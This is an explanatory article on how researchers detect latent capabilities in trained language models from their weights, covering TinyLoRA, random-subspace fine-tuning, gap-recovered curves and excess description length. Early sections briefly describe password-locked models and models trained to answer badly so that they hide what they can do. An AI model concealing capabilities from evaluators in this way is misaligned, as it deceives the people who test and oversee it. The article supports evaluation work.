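# Detecting latent capabilities in trained models from their parameters

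## What a latent capability is and how the weights could reveal it

A latent capability is something that a trained machine-learning model does not do under ordinary prompting but does after a change too small to have taught it. The term is used mostly for large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece and whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers test these models before release to learn what they can do, especially anything dangerous, but a test records only what the model did under those conditions. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point to numerous cases in which people brought out a latent capability, sometimes long after the model's release.

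Some researchers therefore examine the model's weights directly. Training stores everything a model can do in its weights, so a capability that never appears in the model's answers should still leave a trace there. Researchers can retrain a few weights and measure how much the model improves, or add random noise to all of them and examine the outputs.

Two models could both score 20% on a chemistry exam even though one never learned any chemistry and the other learned plenty but was later trained to answer badly. Running the exam again with the same prompts would not tell them apart. Researchers can deliberately build models like the second. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password.

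Less contrived failures produce the same test scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the subject keeps track of what another person wrongly believes. A model trained only to continue text may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity "competence" and its expression on a given occasion "performance".

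The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) turn this into a definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions (a prompting strategy, a way of sampling the output) under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They test whether an output is directed at the task by changing the input. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should change its answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when the plus sign becomes the word "plus". This requirement matters because a model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets this sum right, without doing any addition. Since reliable success under one set of conditions is enough, a model that fails under ten prompts may still have the capability.

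### Three situations that go by one name

Researchers use the word "latent" for at least three situations, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

The most literal is suppression, where the model had the capability and later training covered it up. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small models whose capabilities they had built in themselves. In one task, the model had a routine for counting a certain letter in a string. They then trained it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by a fixed number. A model can get every string right by counting the old letter and adding the difference. Jain and colleagues found that further training mostly produced thin additions like this, which they called wrappers, and left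 the old routine underneath. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought it back, as did a few steps of training on the original data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, with one check on models trained on simple children's stories.

A capability can also be present and unsuppressed while ordinary prompts fail to reach it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests writing a capability as $f|_A \approx g$, meaning the model $f$ behaves like the ideal function $g$ on the set of inputs $A$. For an unreached capability, $A$ includes some phrasings of a question but not the usual ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this by counting how often a model that gets the original wording wrong gets at least one paraphrase right. The gap between this upper bound and consistent success was widest for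 models of middling ability. The measure can overstate hidden knowledge, because a program that guessed independently among four options would be right at least once in ten paraphrases about 94% of the time.

In the remaining, geometric usage, a capability is latent if the weights that would produce it are close to the model's current weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model fully fine-tuned on a task.

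There are two objections to calling such a nearby capability latent. First, Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, which makes the retrained network a different model. Second, the retrained network's success shows only that the original could acquire the capability, much as someone who could learn Danish in a month still cannot speak it. However, Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary of a model is largely conventional, and they propose counting whatever stays fixed across evaluations as part of the model. If a developer plans to publish the weights, anyone will be able to retrain them, so an evaluator has good reason to let a few of them vary.

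The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some tasks are so simple that a small change to any model's weights can teach them. "Answer B to every question" is one such task, and no one would say that the model had this capability all along. A small change is evidence of a latent capability only if there is also an argument that the change carried too little information to have taught the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring this information in bits.

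One could avoid this problem by excluding the geometric usage, roughly as *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) does. Under its definition, a capability is latent if prompting or steering (adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This rule is too strict for the counting models of Jain and colleagues. Pruning showed that the old routine was still intact in those models, and a few steps of training were just another way to uncover it.

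### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model is able to do. A disposition, or propensity, is what it tends to do when it could do several things. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model of a capability makes the chance of success on a task

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

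where $\theta$ is the model's level of capability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the sharpness of the transition. The curve only rises, so more capability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, success is likely only when $\theta$ is between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

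Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of one half, and 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The second option is worth the most on average. A timid model would choose the first and a reckless model the third, though either might be able to compute expected values perfectly well. A low score can therefore come from a model's disposition rather than a lack of ability.

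Dispositions also shift easily. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure that uses system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to move one model along a scale from −3 to +3. The model's weights stay the same, so a tendency observed under one system prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave under another. Regulation has also begun to distinguish dispositions from capabilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires providers to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

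An investigator searching the weights for a capability has right answers to train towards, but one searching for a disposition has to decide which behaviour to look for.

### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) give a clear, small demonstration that a model can have a capability before prompts can elicit it. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, to draw single circles in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The prompt was a short list of numbers specifying colour and size. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue circles. To draw a small blue circle, the model had to have learned colour and size as separate properties that it could recombine.

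Park and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and asked each copy for small blue circles in several ways. The plain way was to supply the numbers for "small" and "blue". In what they call overprompting, they supplied a blue more extreme than the training blue. They also intervened inside the model. Its first layers turn the prompt into a longer vector $h$, and the researchers replaced this with

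$$h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}},$$

which adds blueness and subtracts largeness. Although they describe this as working in activation space, the edit takes place near the model's entrance, on the embedded prompt.

They repeated the training five times from different random starting points. Both interventions produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in every run. Plain prompts began to work at around step 8,000, and only in some runs.

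The ability to draw the requested image seems to have come from the model rather than the interventions, since the same interventions failed on earlier copies. Before the turning point, the model answered a request for a small blue circle with something close to one of its training classes, either a large blue circle or a small red one, depending on which contrast was stronger in the data. The researchers also took the module that embeds the prompt from a finished model and transplanted it into half-trained copies. Plain prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions had. Later training had apparently taught the model to connect the prompt with something it could already draw, and changing the weights in one small part was enough to reveal that ability. The interventions had more chances to succeed, because the researchers tried four values each of $\alpha$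 and $\beta$ and, for overprompting, reported the best of five colours. But those extra chances are unlikely to explain why the onset was the same in all five runs.

This is a toy setting, with two independent concepts and flat coloured shapes. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. Interventions began to produce images of women with hats near step 500,000, while plain prompts still failed at step 2 million. Park and colleagues conjecture from this that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities "suddenly and consistently".

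Later work on language models gives more support to the claim that capabilities emerge "suddenly" than to the claim that they emerge "consistently". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models differing only in their random starting weights can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed the Pythia models, a family of small open language models, and traced abrupt gains to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task. Neither paper looked for hidden capabilities in the runs that failed. But if a run failed because the model never learned the needed pattern, the model lacks the capability, and interventions like those Park and colleagues used should not bring it out.

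*Structured but Silent* (2026) comes closer to a parallel. The task is to label a query, along three axes, by the capabilities needed to answer it. Simple linear classifiers reading the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, got all three labels right for 94.02% of queries. The model itself, given four worked examples and asked for the labels, got 68.04% right. Only the classifiers were right on 29.6% of queries, and only the model was right on 3.6%. The model's internal state evidently contained information that its answers didn't reflect. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples, so they may have supplied part of the skill. Nobody got the model itself to give the better answers, which Park and colleagues did with their circles.

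### The ground around a model

Training changes a model's weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicts a given set of data. The weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

Parameter space has one axis for each weight, so each point in it is a complete model. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one per weight. Training takes small steps downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Curvature is how fast the surface bends upward in a given direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction.

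Consider a model with only two weights and the loss $L = 50w_1^2 + 0.005w_2^2$. The ground forms a long, narrow valley:

```
  w2
   |
 1 +      |      B      |
   |      |             |
   |    steep   flat   steep
   |      |             |
 0 +      |      A      |
   |
   +------+------+------+----> w1
        -0.1     0     0.1
```

Training has stopped at A, where the loss and its gradient are both zero. The curvature is 100 across the valley and 0.01 along it. A step of 0.1 across the valley raises the loss by 0.5, while a step ten times as long, along the valley to B, raises it by only 0.005. Now suppose that the model at B can solve some other task that the model at A fails. Moving the weights from A to B would then bring out the capability while barely changing the loss on ordinary data. Distance alone is a poor measure of change, because B is farther from A than the valley walls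 are, yet its loss on ordinary data is much closer to A's. A real model has billions of axes, so nobody can try the directions one by one.

Fine-tuning is the usual way of making such a move on purpose. It continues training a finished model on a smaller set of data. Jain and colleagues note that the steps are typically ten to a thousand times smaller than in the original training. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each, $W = W_0 + s\,BA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small dimension $r$, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different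 internal structure, so they may reach the same score by different routes, which complicates comparing distances between them.

### Gap recovered and the order of work

Researchers need a common yardstick for how much a small change brings out. The gap recovered is the gain from the small change divided by the gain from full fine-tuning (or, where someone has locked the capability on purpose, from unlocking it):

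$$G = \frac{s_{\text{small}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{base}}}.$$

Suppose both chemistry models score 20% at first and would score 80% after full fine-tuning. If a small change lifts one model to 50%, the gap recovered is 30 points out of 60, or 50%. If the same change lifts the other model to only 21%, the gap recovered is under 2%. This measure therefore distinguishes two models whose initial exam scores were equal.

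The ratio is hard to interpret without the raw scores. If the base score is 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a gain of one percentage point closes half the gap, even though it may be noise. Full fine-tuning can also teach the model new abilities while uncovering latent ones, and the denominator then includes ability the model lacked before fine-tuning.

No theory yet predicts which capabilities a given amount of effort will bring out of a model; *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the unsolved questions. Investigators therefore have to experiment. It makes sense to start by naming a task if they can, because a task with known right answers gives them a loss to minimize. They can then measure how few weights they need to change, or how little data they need, to close a given share of the performance gap. Next, they can examine the neighbourhood of the weights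 by making random changes and measuring curvature, even when they have no task to name. Finally, they need to check their conclusion. They can test whether the change could have taught the model the task, and they can run the same procedure on a model in which someone has deliberately hidden a capability to see whether the procedure finds it.

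## Measuring how small a weight change brings a capability out

If an investigator can name a task and check its answers, the most direct way to look for a latent capability is to train the model on that task while adjusting very little of it. The investigator first scores the original model and a fully fine-tuned copy to measure the performance gap between them. They then train more copies, adjusting only $k$ numbers in each and increasing $k$ several-fold each time, and plot the share of the gap recovered against $k$. If the curve is already high at $k = 10$, the original model probably held most of what the task needs. If the curve stays flat until $k$ reaches the millions, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have had to supply the capability or the investigator may have chosen the wrong numbers to adjust.

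### Random subspaces

The procedure goes back to Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. For a network with $D$ weights they wrote

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Training changes only $z$, although every weight in the network moves as a result. With three weights and $d = 1$, for example, training can only slide the model along one line through three-dimensional space. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ at which the network reaches some fraction, usually 90%, of the performance of ordinary training.

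For a network of about 200,000 weights that learned to read handwritten digits, they found an intrinsic dimension of about 750. The network started from random weights, so adjusting 750 numbers was enough to teach it a capability it didn't have. A small $k$ is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a latent capability. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same method to language models that had already gone through their main training. It reported that adjusting 200 numbers brought RoBERTa to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

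One can also pick $k$ individual weights at random and freeze all the others, which amounts to a matrix $P$ with a single 1 in each column. This is the approach in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. While 10 to 100 weights close up to half of the gap, closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve fits the rise. If $k$ is on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

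$$G(k) = \frac{1}{1 + (k_{1/2}/k)^a},$$

where $k_{1/2}$ is the number of weights that closes half the gap and $a$ sets the steepness. Suppose that 100 weights close half of it and 10,000 close 95%. Then $a$ is about 0.64, and the curve passes through 19% at 10 weights and 81% at 1,000. An investigator could fit the curve to a few cheap runs and estimate the rest, though runs from the low end alone would leave a lot of uncertainty about the top.

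The paper reports the same scaling across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. It presents its counts as upper bounds on the number of weights needed, since a better choice of weights might bring out the capability with fewer.

### How TinyLoRA gets down to 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) chose the subspace using the model's own weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. Each column of $V$ is an input direction, the matching column of $U$ is the output direction to which $W$ sends it, and the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ is the factor by which $W$ scales it. The truncated version keeps only the $r$ pairs with the largest factors, and Morris and colleagues used $r = 2$.

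An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes these pieces and trains a small matrix $R$ of size $r$ by $r$ between them, so that $W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$. TinyLoRA doesn't train $R$ directly. It builds $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_i$, and trains only their coefficients:

$$R = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

Take $u = 1$, strengths of 10 and 4, and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = 0.1.$$

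Changing the single number $v$ during training alters how the matrix maps its two strongest input directions. Before training, an input along the first direction produces an output of 10 along the first output direction. After training, it produces 10.5 along the first output direction and 0.08 along the second. An input along the second direction produces 4 along the second output direction before training. After training, it produces 4.12 along the second output direction and −1 along the first.

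The last step is to have several matrices share one number. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, so one number per matrix makes 196. If about fifteen matrices share each number, the total falls to 13.

Morris and colleagues trained these numbers by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems at school level. The model writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The training method, called GRPO, then makes the better solutions more likely. It gives solution $j$ the weight

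$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they also trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given solution word by word.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already tuned to follow instructions, scored 76% before this training. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 91% by training 13 numbers and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and worked best with a million or more. Full fine-tuning scored within five points of 91%, so reinforcement learning with 13 numbers achieved at least three quarters of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training a single number added about four points.

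Larger models needed fewer numbers to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models. Values of $k$ are therefore not directly comparable between models of different sizes.

### One model, two starting scores

In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks, including the American math competitions AMC and AIME. The model averaged 40.3% before this training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore achieved 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%. On AMC, training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%.

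In the same table, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Training 13 numbers in this second setup raises the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points compared with 15 in the first experiment. Full fine-tuning raises it to 91.7%.

Part of the discrepancy looks like a mix-up between two models. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which lists 88.2% on GSM8K, 64.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark and the same average of 40.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model before any instruction tuning. If the rows do belong to the base model, the recovered fractions of 66% and 87% compare a trained Instruct model with another model's starting point. This may matter because when Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues trained the Instruct model with ordinary LoRA in *How Low Can You Go* (2026), it gained only 2.9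 points on MATH-500, while the table of Morris and colleagues implies a gain of 13.6 points for full fine-tuning. The fractions for the harder benchmarks are not reliable until someone measures the Instruct model's starting scores in the same setup. The first GSM8K experiment does not depend on the borrowed rows.

The way a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) also matters a great deal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the untrained base model both ways, with the same weights, prompts and grader. It scored 64.9% on GSM8K with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding.

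Kulkarni and colleagues then trained 16 numbers in the base model with GRPO. The score rose by 12.7 points with sampling and by 0.5 points with greedy decoding. Apparently the training mostly made the model give its best answer more consistently. A similar effect may explain much of the jump from 76% to 91%, though this comparison used the base model, not the Instruct version. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer solutions.

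Models need little training to learn changes of style and format. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* shows in a simplified model that training teaches the format of an answer before the capability, and recommends scoring only the answer itself. An investigator should also measure the original model with good prompts and greedy decoding before attributing any gain to the weight change. The GSM8K gain still counts as elicitation, since a model that can get 88% plainly has the ability to solve these problems, but it is a poor example of weight training revealing a capability that ordinary testing would have missed.

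### What 208 bits can hold

The trained update consists of 13 numbers stored at 16 bits each, so it holds at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes. A whole number between 1 and 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the update could store at most 31 memorized answers of that size. The gain from 76% to 91% on the GSM8K test set corresponds to nearly 200 of its 1,319 problems, which is more answers than the update can hold.

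The count leaves out the fixed random matrices because a short seed can regenerate them and nobody fitted them to the task. With one coefficient per matrix and $r = 2$, they have 784 entries across the whole model, which take far more space than the update. They would add to the count only if someone had tried many seeds and kept the best, which would add 10 bits for 1,024 seeds. Morris and colleagues instead averaged over three seeds.

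The bit count also leaves out the training settings. The learning rate (the size of each training step) was the best of seven tried, which adds under 3 bits. The rank $r$ and the sharing scheme came from earlier trials and add a few more. These additions don't change the count's order of magnitude.

The base model is a much bigger omission. The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from its 7.6 billion weights, and the update is meaningless without them. The bound therefore shows only that training supplied at most 208 bits, given the base model and a fixed recipe.

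This makes it very unlikely that training taught the model arithmetic from nothing, but training could still have taught a short rule, such as "write out more steps", that makes existing skills work better. The update could hold at most 208 bits, and the model may have learned less than that. Excess description length is meant to measure how much a model learned, and *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level.

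### Choices that move the curve

The same value of $k$ can mean different things depending on which $k$ numbers are trained. Random individual weights have no special relation to the model's computation, whereas TinyLoRA's coefficients act on the strongest directions of every matrix and so reuse structure from the original training. Increasing $r$, the number of frozen singular directions kept, from 1 to 2 helped a little, but larger values hurt. Morris and colleagues suspect that keeping more directions made the few trained numbers harder to optimize. Sharing a trained number among matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing it among matrices of the same type. They did not test TinyLoRA with random directions in place of the singular ones, so nobody knows how much of its efficiency comes from using the singular directions.

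The training signal made an even larger difference on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues attribute this to what each method trains the update to store. A written solution contains many details, most of them irrelevant to whether the answer is right, and supervised training teaches the model to reproduce all of them. Reinforcement learning only signals whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts each give at most 90,000 bits of reward. That is still far more than 208 bits, but features of the text unrelated to success tend to cancel out.

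This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised runs used solutions from the dataset, while the reinforcement runs used the model's own attempts. Imitating the style of the dataset's solutions may itself require a larger weight change. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. A supervised run on correct solutions that the model wrote itself would help separate the two explanations.

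Reinforcement learning with GRPO can't amplify a capability that the model never shows. If all four attempts at a problem fail, none of them is better than average, so the problem contributes nothing to training. When a model never shows the capability, demonstrations are useful even if they require training more parameters.

A bad learning rate can produce a false negative. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves each trained number by at most about the learning rate at each step. In the runs of Kulkarni and colleagues that trained a single number, the rate was 0.0005 and a typical run took about 395 steps, so the number could move about 0.2 from zero. At a tenth of that rate, it could not have moved past 0.02 and would have missed a useful setting at 0.1. The best rate changes with the number of trained parameters, so Morris and colleagues searched for it again at each size. If an investigator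 uses one rate throughout, the resulting curve may partly reflect how badly that rate suits each size. Picking the best of seven noisy scores inflates the result slightly, so it is safer to choose the rate on separate problems.

### Searching without gradients

An update with only a handful of numbers to set can be trained without gradients. LlMBO, a method from Kulkarni and colleagues, keeps the TinyLoRA update but replaces GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which searches for good settings when each trial is noisy and takes a lot of compute.

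Each trial loads one setting of the numbers into the model and counts how many of 256 training problems it solves. If it solves 160, the estimated success rate is 62.5% with a standard error of about three points, which is as large as many of the gains being measured. The method therefore fits a Gaussian process to all trials so far. This statistical model predicts the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial comes from a box around the best setting found. The box doubles in size after three successes in a row, shrinks after repeated failures, and restarts somewhere new when it becomes too small.

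Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two methods on ten models in 2,098 training runs, giving both the same random matrices. Their GRPO results on the base model Qwen2.5-7B are also a good example of the curve the procedure is meant to produce. Before this training, the model scored 43.5% on MATH-500 when sampled. The ceiling in the table below is an ordinary LoRA with 81 million numbers.

| Numbers trained | Gain in points | Gap recovered |
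| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 24% |
| 8 | 10.1 | 35% |
| 16 | 14.3 | 50% |
| 64 | 14.4 | 51% |
| 256 | 16.9 | 59% |
| 81 million | 28.5 | 100% |

The curve is less smooth than a logistic fit would suggest, with a dip when two numbers are tuned. In the same subspaces, Bayesian optimization gained 7.1 points with two numbers, against 2.2 for GRPO, so the subspace contained better settings that gradient training did not find. A curve drawn with a single optimizer can therefore overstate how many numbers a capability needs.

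The decoding method also affects this curve. The same untrained model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, so 20.5 points of the 28.5-point gain at the top of the table only raise the sampled score to the untrained model's greedy score.

Bayesian optimization needs only a count of successes, so an evaluator can use it to optimize greedy accuracy directly, which GRPO cannot do. It used about 30% of GRPO's training computation and no more memory than running the model. But its advantage over GRPO faded at eight or more numbers, and with 256 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it finished 10.4 points behind on GSM8K. Results also varied a lot between random seeds, because a single search can find or miss a gain of several points.

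### Qwen models and possible contamination

Most of the striking results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance as Qwen models. With 100 trained parameters, a small Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of about the same size scored 74%. With fewer than five, the Llama model they tested barely improved.

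Kulkarni and colleagues found that training four or fewer numbers with GRPO added at most 1.9 points to the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Bayesian optimization added at most 2.7. Before training, Llama scored 14.5% on GSM8K when sampled and 43.9% when decoded greedily, so it could already solve many problems that it usually got wrong when sampled. Yet training 16 numbers with GRPO raised its sampled score by only 2.8 points, and Bayesian optimization did no better. A flat curve at small $k$ can therefore mean that no change within the chosen subspace brings the capability out well, even though the model has it.

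One possible reason for Qwen's advantage is contamination, meaning that its training data included the benchmark problems or close variants of them. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility, citing *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), and mention differences in architecture and original training as alternatives. If a model had memorized solutions to GSM8K, a tiny update might only have to trigger recall. This would still be elicitation, but of memorized solutions to particular problems rather than a general ability to solve them.

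The 208-bit bound doesn't rule out memorization, because the memorized solutions would already be in the base model. Keeping the test problems out of the fine-tuning data doesn't rule it out either, since the base model would have been trained on them. One remedy is to change the numbers in each problem and check whether the answers change correctly, as Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability would require. Another is to use problems written after the model's training ended.

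*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found its scaling in several model families and subject areas, so contamination in Qwen is unlikely to explain why small changes work in general. The claim that 13 numbers are enough is based on results from Qwen models in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether it extends to fields such as science or creative writing.

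## Telling a capability that was brought out from one that was taught

A small update can teach a new capability if that capability is compact enough, as Li and colleagues showed when they trained a network to read digits. The number of trained parameters therefore isn't enough to tell whether an update taught a capability or brought out an existing one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the relationship between that number and how much of the performance gap the update closes might still help to distinguish the two.

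Researchers have proposed two further kinds of evidence. Excess description length measures how much information the training data had to supply before the model could predict the answers. The shift adapter tests whether an update that does the same thing to every input is enough to produce the capability. If it is, the original model must be doing the computation that differs from one question to the next.

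### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* builds on prequential coding, a way of compressing a list of answers with a model that is still learning. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. For the first question, both compute the model's probability for each possible answer, and they use a code that gives likelier answers shorter codewords. An answer with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. Both then train their copies on the first question and its answer in the same way, and move on to the second. Their copies stay identical, so Alice never needs to send any weights.

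The total cost is the prequential minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after training on $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ is its loss on the label $y_i$ for the input $x_i$, before any training on that label. Even the finished model can't predict every answer with certainty, so part of this cost would remain however well it had learned. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts that part:

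$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the final model and $L_{\text{test}}$ its average loss on new examples. Training may pass over the data several times, but only the loss at the first encounter enters the sum. Later passes affect only the final test loss. An investigator can therefore compute EDL from an ordinary training log and a test set.

Suppose two models each train on five yes-or-no labels, and both start by guessing, which costs 1 bit per label.

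| | Loss on the five labels, in bits | Sum | Test loss | EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 |
| Model B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 − 1.5 = 2.2 |

Model A improved more than model B while absorbing half as much information. A's loss fell by 0.9 bits for an EDL of 1.1, while B's fell by 0.7 for an EDL of 2.2. The difference is in the direction we would expect if A already had the capability and B had to learn it.

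But the two numbers do not establish that, because EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model. If the investigator had trained A on all five labels in one batch, A's loss on each label would have been its starting loss of 1.0. The sum would then be 5.0 and the EDL 4.5 (assuming the same final test loss), twice the figure for B. A lower learning rate could also make A's steep curve resemble B's. The order of the examples changes the sum too, since a revealing example saves more bits if it comes early. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* treats the value from a single run as an estimate and recommends reporting its variance, especially for small datasets. It also recommends using the same training procedure for every model in a comparison.

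### Random labels, rare inputs and answer formats

The paper uses several toy models to show what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random. If each label is one of four equally likely options, it takes 2 bits to encode, so 100 labels take 200 bits. A model can memorize them over many passes, but this doesn't help with new random labels, which still take 2 bits each. The subtraction therefore leaves an EDL of about zero however long training lasts, though EDL can become negative if further training makes the model worse on new data. Investigators can use this as a simple control by shuffling the labels, training again and checking that the EDL disappears.

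In another toy model, a rule saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs, so learning it lowers the average test loss by only $\pi\Delta$. For example, a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers it by 0.01 bits per example. An investigator who measured a low EDL over general conversation could thus overlook a large change in how the model answers questions about, say, one class of toxins.

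A different problem arises when the training answers share a format, such as all beginning with "The answer is". The model learns this phrase within a few examples, so EDL per example falls. It may rise again later if the model still has to learn the task itself. An investigator who used only a small dataset would see just the fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation. Scoring only the answer, not the opening phrase, avoids this, as the previous section recommended.

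### Repeating the measurement with more data

Because a single EDL value is so uninformative, the test for elicitation depends on how EDL changes with dataset size. The paper associates elicitation with EDL per example that falls from the start and total EDL that is small compared with the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example may rise before it falls, and total EDL is large compared with the improvement.

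An idealized case shows where these patterns come from. Suppose that two models start at a loss of 2 bits and eventually drop to 0.2. One drops after its first example, and the other only after its hundredth. An investigator trains each model afresh on datasets of four sizes:

| Training examples | EDL per example, early drop | EDL per example, late drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0 |
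| 100 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.18 |

With ten examples, the slower model has learned nothing that helps on new data, so its EDL is zero. With 100, it has used as many bits to encode each label as it needed before training, but it can now predict new labels. After that, more examples only spread the total EDL over a larger dataset.

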